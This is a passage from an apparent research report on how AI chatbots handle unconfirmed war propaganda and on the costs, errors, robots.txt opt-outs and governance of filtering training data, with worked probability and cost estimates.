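Models don't reliably do this by themselves. Schuster and colleagues repeated their experiment with the added option "Can't be answered", which was a good choice when two equally plausible tables disagreed and neither had a source. Models gave this option an average probability of between 0.2 and 59 percent, and only one model went above 50 percent. Adding sources made little difference for most models.

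Common tests may encourage chatbots to guess. Adila et al. and Hwang et al. both count an answer as correct if it contains the expected words. A chatbot that says it found no confirmation gets no credit, even when that is the most accurate description of the evidence. Tuning a system only on such tests would reward it for guessing.

A lack of independent confirmation is stronger evidence against a claim when outlets would be more likely to report the event if it had happened. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before the search, and independent outlets never report false claims. If they would report a real event 90 percent of the time, as they might with the capture of a large town, finding no report lowers the probability that it happened to 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or 9 percent. If they would report it only 20 percent of the time, as with a dispute on a village council, the probability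 falls only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 1), or 44 percent. The chatbot should express strong doubt in the first case, but in the second it can say little more than that one source reports the event.

### When a caveat is enough

Claude's answer about Volnoye is a good example because it attributed the claim to Russia and noted the lack of independent confirmation. Readers learn who is making the claim and why to doubt it, which they wouldn't if the answer had left the claim out.

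A caveat should come before the claim or in the same sentence. Meta AI put its caveat about the supposed *Le Point* story in the sixth paragraph, and many readers would have stopped before then. The caveat should also name the actual source, because readers can't tell from "some reports suggest" that all the reports come from one company in Crimea.

A caveat is too weak when good evidence contradicts a claim. If Russia shelled a monastery and a disinformation network blames Ukraine, the chatbot should say that the network's story is false. Describing "conflicting reports" would treat a fabrication as equal to the evidence against it, which Demos objected to in its audit.

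Even a well-attributed summary of an invented accusation against a named person, such as the one in the fake video about James Talarico, can spread the story. If a user asks about the accusation, the chatbot can say that it found no reliable report of it, without repeating the details. It should leave the accusation out of answers to general questions about the person.

A model should refuse to answer only when even a careful answer could do harm. A user who gets no answer may turn to an ordinary search engine, and in NPR's test the search engines left false stories unchallenged more often than the chatbots did.

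## What filtering removes by mistake and what it costs to run

Every filter deletes some legitimate text and costs money to run and update. The computing is fairly cheap. The larger loss may come from wrongly deleted pages and from good publishers that keep their articles out of the crawl.

### Lost text

The best-known measurement comes from *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), which examined C4, a corpus Google built from Common Crawl's April 2019 release. One of C4's filters dropped every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words, such as "sex". The list was originally meant to stop a search engine from suggesting those words.

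The list removed 7.6 percent of the pages but 21 percent of the text, probably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word. Only 31 percent of a sample of the removed pages were mainly sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. According to a program that sorted pages by dialect, the list removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those in White-aligned English. The program was trained on tweets, so its labels for web pages are rough, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

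Domain lists remove much less. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline for preparing training text. The pipeline used a public list of adult, malicious and similar domains, which removed 0.26 percent of the text in a sample from a 2025 crawl. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), a search model that covers about 200 million pages, dropped 2.6 percent of its addresses after similar checks. Most of those addresses were adult sites.

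Quality filters remove far more. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested seven filters on Common Crawl sentences that mention a known person. Two of them kept pages that resembled a trusted collection, either Wikipedia or pages recommended by Reddit users.

| Filter | What the researchers counted | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Domain list, in *FLUX* | Text | 0.26% |
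| Domain and address checks, in *Octen-WebGR* | Web addresses | 2.6% |
| C4's word list, in Dodge and colleagues | Pages | 7.6% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia, in Stranisci and Hardmeier | Sentences naming people | 11–17% |
| Similarity to pages recommended on Reddit, in Stranisci and Hardmeier | Sentences naming people | 33–45% |

Which group loses the largest share of its sentences depends on the filter, so a developer can't assume that a result for one filter applies to another. C4's word list removed 4.2 percent of the sentences naming Western women and 2.3 percent of those naming Western men. The two quality filters, which delete much more, removed a larger share of the sentences about men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters affect women most, which is true of the word list but not of the quality filters.

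Human readers would consider many of these deletions mistakes. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, had two linguistics students review 500 sentences from Common Crawl. The students would have kept 88.5 percent of the content that four common filters for hateful, toxic or sexual language had flagged. The figure for all flagged text could be quite different, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which automated systems disagreed. The students also tended to protect political text, citing the loss of a political viewpoint as a reason to keep 54 sentences and slanted political framing as a reason to remove 17.

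*propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which standard text-filtering rules deleted 18 percent of high-quality text, and switching the rules off for good pages improved the resulting model. It also notes that a popular filter for "educational value" favours history and science over business, travel and entertainment. *AboutMe* (2024) found that quality filters removed text about some occupations more often than others.

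None of these filters is designed to detect propaganda. The nearest comparison is the exclusion list that Tonneau and colleagues tested on search results, where 57 percent of the flagged pages did not support a pro-Kremlin narrative. A developer would not miss some of these pages, since a harmless page on a propaganda site may be a copy of a news agency report already in the corpus.

### Small languages, dissidents and new local media

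A filter designed for English can wrongly remove large amounts of text in other languages. Some rules drop lines that don't end in punctuation, which makes no sense for a language that doesn't mark the end of a sentence. Rules about word length fail in languages written without spaces between words. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual corpus, compared ways of adapting English rules and ruled out settings in which a single filter would have deleted over 75 percent of a language's text.

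Small languages also have less training text. For TildeOpen, Bergmanis and colleagues had 397 billion tokens of English, 9.8 billion of Latvian and only about 10 million of Latgalian, a regional language of Latvia. To compensate, they repeated the text in the smaller languages up to about two and a half times. Wrongly filtering out one large news site would hardly matter in English, but in Latgalian the model might lose much of what it could learn about current events in that language.

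Dissident outlets can look like covert propaganda sites. An exiled newspaper blocked by its government may move between domains, run identical copies at several addresses and hide its staff's names for their safety. Investigators use each of these signs to find coordinated networks. Under NewsGuard's criteria, an outlet that concealed its owners, editors and writers would lose up to 17.5 points out of 100, even if every article was accurate. Filters that select by subject can also remove dissident journalism, as Tilde's topic filter for Russian text probably did.

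A filter that treats unrated sites as bad also excludes new local newspapers, which could make data voids worse. If a town's only newspaper is missing from the search results, a fake local site has no competition on questions about the town council.

An operator can reduce these losses by having a person make the final decision on listing any site that is in a small language or claims to be in exile. Human review is affordable for a list of a few hundred domains, but not for a quality filter that scores billions of pages.

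### Does a model need to see false claims?

Some false text may be worth keeping. If a developer deletes every page claiming that Ukraine puts dead soldiers into meat products, the model may first encounter the story in a user's question. It then has no information about where the story came from or why it is false. The model might also be worse at recognising a Pravda article, because its training data contained none.

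Research on toxic language gives this argument some support. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues in which removing toxic text from the training data made models worse at identifying toxicity. But Stranisci and colleagues cite the same study as showing that the removal also made models produce less unsafe text.

This may not carry over well to false claims. A model can learn to recognise an insult from its wording, so it needs examples of insults. To reject a false story about who shelled a monastery, it mainly needs accurate reports of the shelling, and a filter aimed at propaganda sites leaves those in place. Fact-checks also repeat a claim before refuting it, so a model trained on them sees both the claim and the refutation. A story that somebody invents after training is new to the model regardless of what the developer deleted.

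The argument that filtering removes useful knowledge is therefore strongest for stories that nobody has debunked. It is also stronger for recognising a network's style than for knowing whether a claim is true. Researchers could test this directly by training three copies of a model, one with the Pravda articles deleted, one with them labelled and one with them left alone. They could then ask each copy to judge whether the stories are true and to identify the network's articles.

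#### Labelling instead of deleting

A developer can label suspect text in two ways. It can add a line to the document itself, such as a note that the page comes from a network run by TigerWeb, so that the model learns the claim together with its source. Or it can store the label separately and decide later how to use it. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, the developers of Meta's Llama 3 took the second approach, detecting toxic text without removing it and later using the results to apply their safety policy.

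An advantage of separate labels is that other people can reuse them. Idahl and colleagues trained small models to label documents on 18 properties, including commercial bias and how quickly the content goes out of date, and published labels for more than three billion documents. One developer can then exclude heavily commercial pages while another keeps them, which would be impossible if those pages had already been deleted.

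The drawback of labelling propaganda is that the model still trains on it. Labels may not be enough to counter it, because repetition easily outweighs a model's preference for better sources. A compromise would be to delete the thousands of copies and keep a few labelled examples along with every fact-check. The model could then learn what the network publishes without training on its claims more often than on the rebuttals.

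### Good publishers are leaving the crawl

A filter can only choose among pages that a crawler has fetched. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to name crawlers and list the pages each may not fetch. Compliance is voluntary, but research suggests that the major AI crawlers generally obey.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, classified using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation ones. The reputable share was 23 percent in September 2023. Reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI crawlers, while misinformation sites averaged fewer than one.

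For a training corpus, the most important crawler is Common Crawl's, called CCBot. In May 2025, 48.3 percent of the reputable sites barred it, compared with 3.1 percent of the misinformation sites. The effect on the mix of sites is:

new ratio = old ratio × (1 − share of misinformation sites that bar the crawler) / (1 − share of reputable sites that bar it)

With these figures, the ratio of misinformation sites to reputable ones rises by a factor of 0.969/0.517, or about 1.9. A crawler that would otherwise collect 1,000 reputable sites and 200 misinformation sites of equal size would instead get 517 and 194, raising the misinformation share from 17 to 27 percent before any filter runs. To restore the original balance, a filter would have to remove almost half of the remaining misinformation sites and no reputable ones.

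The real effect is probably smaller, because older crawls still contain articles from before the publishers opted out, and a few large newspapers can supply more text than hundreds of small sites. Popularity also explains part of the gap. Of the 13 misinformation sites that ranked in the world's top 10,000 and had a robots.txt file, four barred at least one AI crawler, a much higher share than among misinformation sites in general.

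Some sites also block crawlers at the server, regardless of what their robots.txt file allows. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, about a quarter of sites in both groups refused them. The study shows what publishers ask for, but it didn't examine any company's training data, so it doesn't show what models learned.

Even so, some developers apply opt-outs to text that others crawled earlier, which removes the older articles too. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a multilingual corpus whose developers filtered two existing collections, dropping every site that barred CCBot as of July 2024. They also dropped sites with no robots.txt file. This second rule would partly offset the tilt toward misinformation among news sites, because about 27 percent of the working misinformation sites had no valid file,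 compared with 4 percent of the reputable ones.

Search is also affected. In May 2025, 45 percent of reputable sites barred ChatGPT-User, the name ChatGPT uses when it fetches pages at a user's request.

A developer can recover some of this text by paying publishers for the right to train on their articles, or quote them in answers, even if their robots.txt files block its crawler. But each deal helps only the company that signs it. Open corpora and small developers still depend on what crawlers can collect, so the tilt would be worst in the models with the least funding. Developers also have more reason to pay a large English-language newspaper than a local one in Latvia.

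### The price of reading a billion pages

A domain lookup costs almost nothing. A program extracts the domain from each page's address and checks whether it is in a table held in memory. At an assumed million lookups a second, one computer would check a billion pages in about 17 minutes, for well under a dollar.

Having a language model read the pages costs much more. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) lists GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest current model, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. The cost also depends on the length of a page. Idahl and colleagues' system processed 27 documents and 50,100 tokens a second, or about 1,860 tokens per document. About 800 of those were instructions, which leaves roughly 1,000 tokens of text.

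Suppose the instructions for a propaganda check take another 500 tokens and the model answers in five. The cost is then:

cost = pages × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

= 1,000,000,000 × (1,500 × $0.0000001 + 5 × $0.0000005)

= $152,500

The estimate is sensitive to how the developer sets up the task:

| Method | Cost for a billion pages |
|---|---|
| Domain lookup | Under $1 |
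| Small model on rented chips | About $31,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna, one question per page | $152,500 |
| Same, with 500 tokens of reasoning before each answer | $402,500 |
| GPT-6 Luna, twenty questions asked separately | $3.05 million |

The last two rows are closer to how Tonneau and colleagues ran their tests, which used GPT-5-nano at its high reasoning setting and told it which narrative to look for on each page. A developer with a web crawl doesn't know in advance which of the twenty narratives a page might contain. Asking about all twenty at once would be much cheaper but could make the model less accurate.

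The second row is based on a model with 4 billion parameters from Idahl and colleagues. It took 10.3 hours to label a million documents on one Nvidia H100 chip, so a billion would take 10,300 chip-hours. The cost assumes a rental price of $3 an hour. The group's models don't detect propaganda, so a developer would have to train a similar one for that purpose. For comparison, training TildeOpen took about 1.5 million chip-hours on a different kind of chip.

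Time is no obstacle for a large company either. Idahl and colleagues labelled about 500 million documents in three and a half hours by using 3,936 chips at once.

The cost depends heavily on when the model reads the pages. Dolma 3 started with 252.6 billion pages and had 9.7 billion left after removing duplicates. At Luna's price, asking one question about every page would cost about $38.5 million before deduplication and about $1.5 million after it. A developer could save still more by first applying the domain list and then a cheap topic classifier. If only 5 percent of a billion pages were about subjects that propagandists care about, having Luna read those would cost roughly $7,600.

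These prices also go out of date quickly. According to Franzen, Luna's input price is half that of the model it replaced. Cost is therefore a weak reason for a company training a large model not to read the pages. Errors are a better reason, because even a small rate of wrong flags affects millions of pages in a corpus this size.

### Delay and upkeep

Checks during a search have to finish while the user waits. Looking up ten domains adds no noticeable delay. Luna can read ten retrieved pages at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest one. This would cost about 0.15 cents per answer, or $1.5 million for a billion answers.

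The voting methods take longer because some steps depend on earlier ones. ReliabilityRAG adds two rounds of work before the final answer, one to answer the question from each page separately and one to compare up to 45 pairs of answers. If each round took half a second, the user would wait an extra second. That seems acceptable for a question about a war but annoying for one about opening hours, so an operator could run the full check only on disputed or newsworthy subjects.

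A search company can also score pages and store the results when it indexes them, which removes most of the delay. This doesn't help with pages that appeared minutes ago, and invented stories often spread through such pages.

Keeping a list current requires human reviewers. *MANTIS* (2025), which describes a system for finding malicious domains, gives one of the few measurements of review time. An expert needs two to three minutes to verify a suspect domain after software has gathered its registration records, certificates, screenshots and other evidence. At that speed, checking 10,000 domains would take about 420 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work.

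News sites would take longer, because somebody has to read the articles and perhaps contact the owner. False alarms add to the work. At the 5 percent precision of Hounsel and colleagues' live trial, an expert who took two and a half minutes per site would spend 50 minutes checking alerts for every real disinformation site found.

Old entries need checking as well. Someone else can buy an expired domain, and the new owner would inherit the listing.

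### Who controls the filter

Whoever sets a filter decides what a model's users won't see, and users are unlikely to notice that something is missing. A government could press a company to block the government's critics, or a company could quietly block its own. Organizations that rate sources already face accusations of political bias, and outsiders can't check such accusations if the list of blocked sources is secret.

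Mistakes can also spread between developers who share a list. *FLUX*, *Octen-WebGR* and the Lucie corpus all used blacklists from Toulouse Capitole, a French university. Sharing lists saves a lot of duplicated work, but a site the university lists by mistake could disappear from several models at once.

Developers disclose little about their filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found no mention of filtering harmful text from the training data in those for ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. Others gave the subject only a sentence or two. The researchers noticed that newer reports tended to be vaguer than those from a few years earlier.

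Publishing a domain list takes almost no effort, since it is a text file. *Octen-WebGR*'s developers take removal requests by email and publish each change to their table of addresses, so anyone can see what was removed. A developer could publish additions to an exclusion list in the same way, with a date and a reason for each.

Appeals cost more, and how much depends mostly on what the list covers. A list of a few hundred domains from known networks would probably attract few serious appeals. A reputation cut-off that excludes thousands of real newspapers would attract many, and each would need someone to assess the outlet's journalism. A successful appeal can restore a site to search results immediately, but not to a model already trained without it.

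Outside auditors need to see the deleted text as well as the text that remains. Dodge and colleagues made this possible for C4 by hosting copies made with and without the word-list filter, because recreating the corpus from Google's scripts would have cost each research group thousands of dollars. Stranisci and colleagues want developers to publish how often a filter flags text about different groups of people.

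Most of an audit's cost is paying people to read pages. With a random sample of 1,000 deleted pages, auditors could estimate the share deleted by mistake to within about three percentage points. If two people each spent five minutes on every page, reading the sample would take 167 hours in total. Doing this for all 34 of TildeOpen's languages would take nearly three person-years, which would be expensive for a university but cost far less than training a large commercial model.

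Keeping a domain list secret probably gains little. The main argument for secrecy is that propagandists can see which domains are on a public list and move to new ones. But they can find out much the same thing by asking a chatbot about their own stories and checking the links.

The details of a text classifier are more sensitive, because a propagandist could keep rewriting an article until it passed. Tonneau and colleagues released their labelled pages only to approved researchers, partly for this reason. Developers could likewise show their classifiers, cut-offs and technical traces only to auditors who agree to keep them private, while publishing the domains they exclude.
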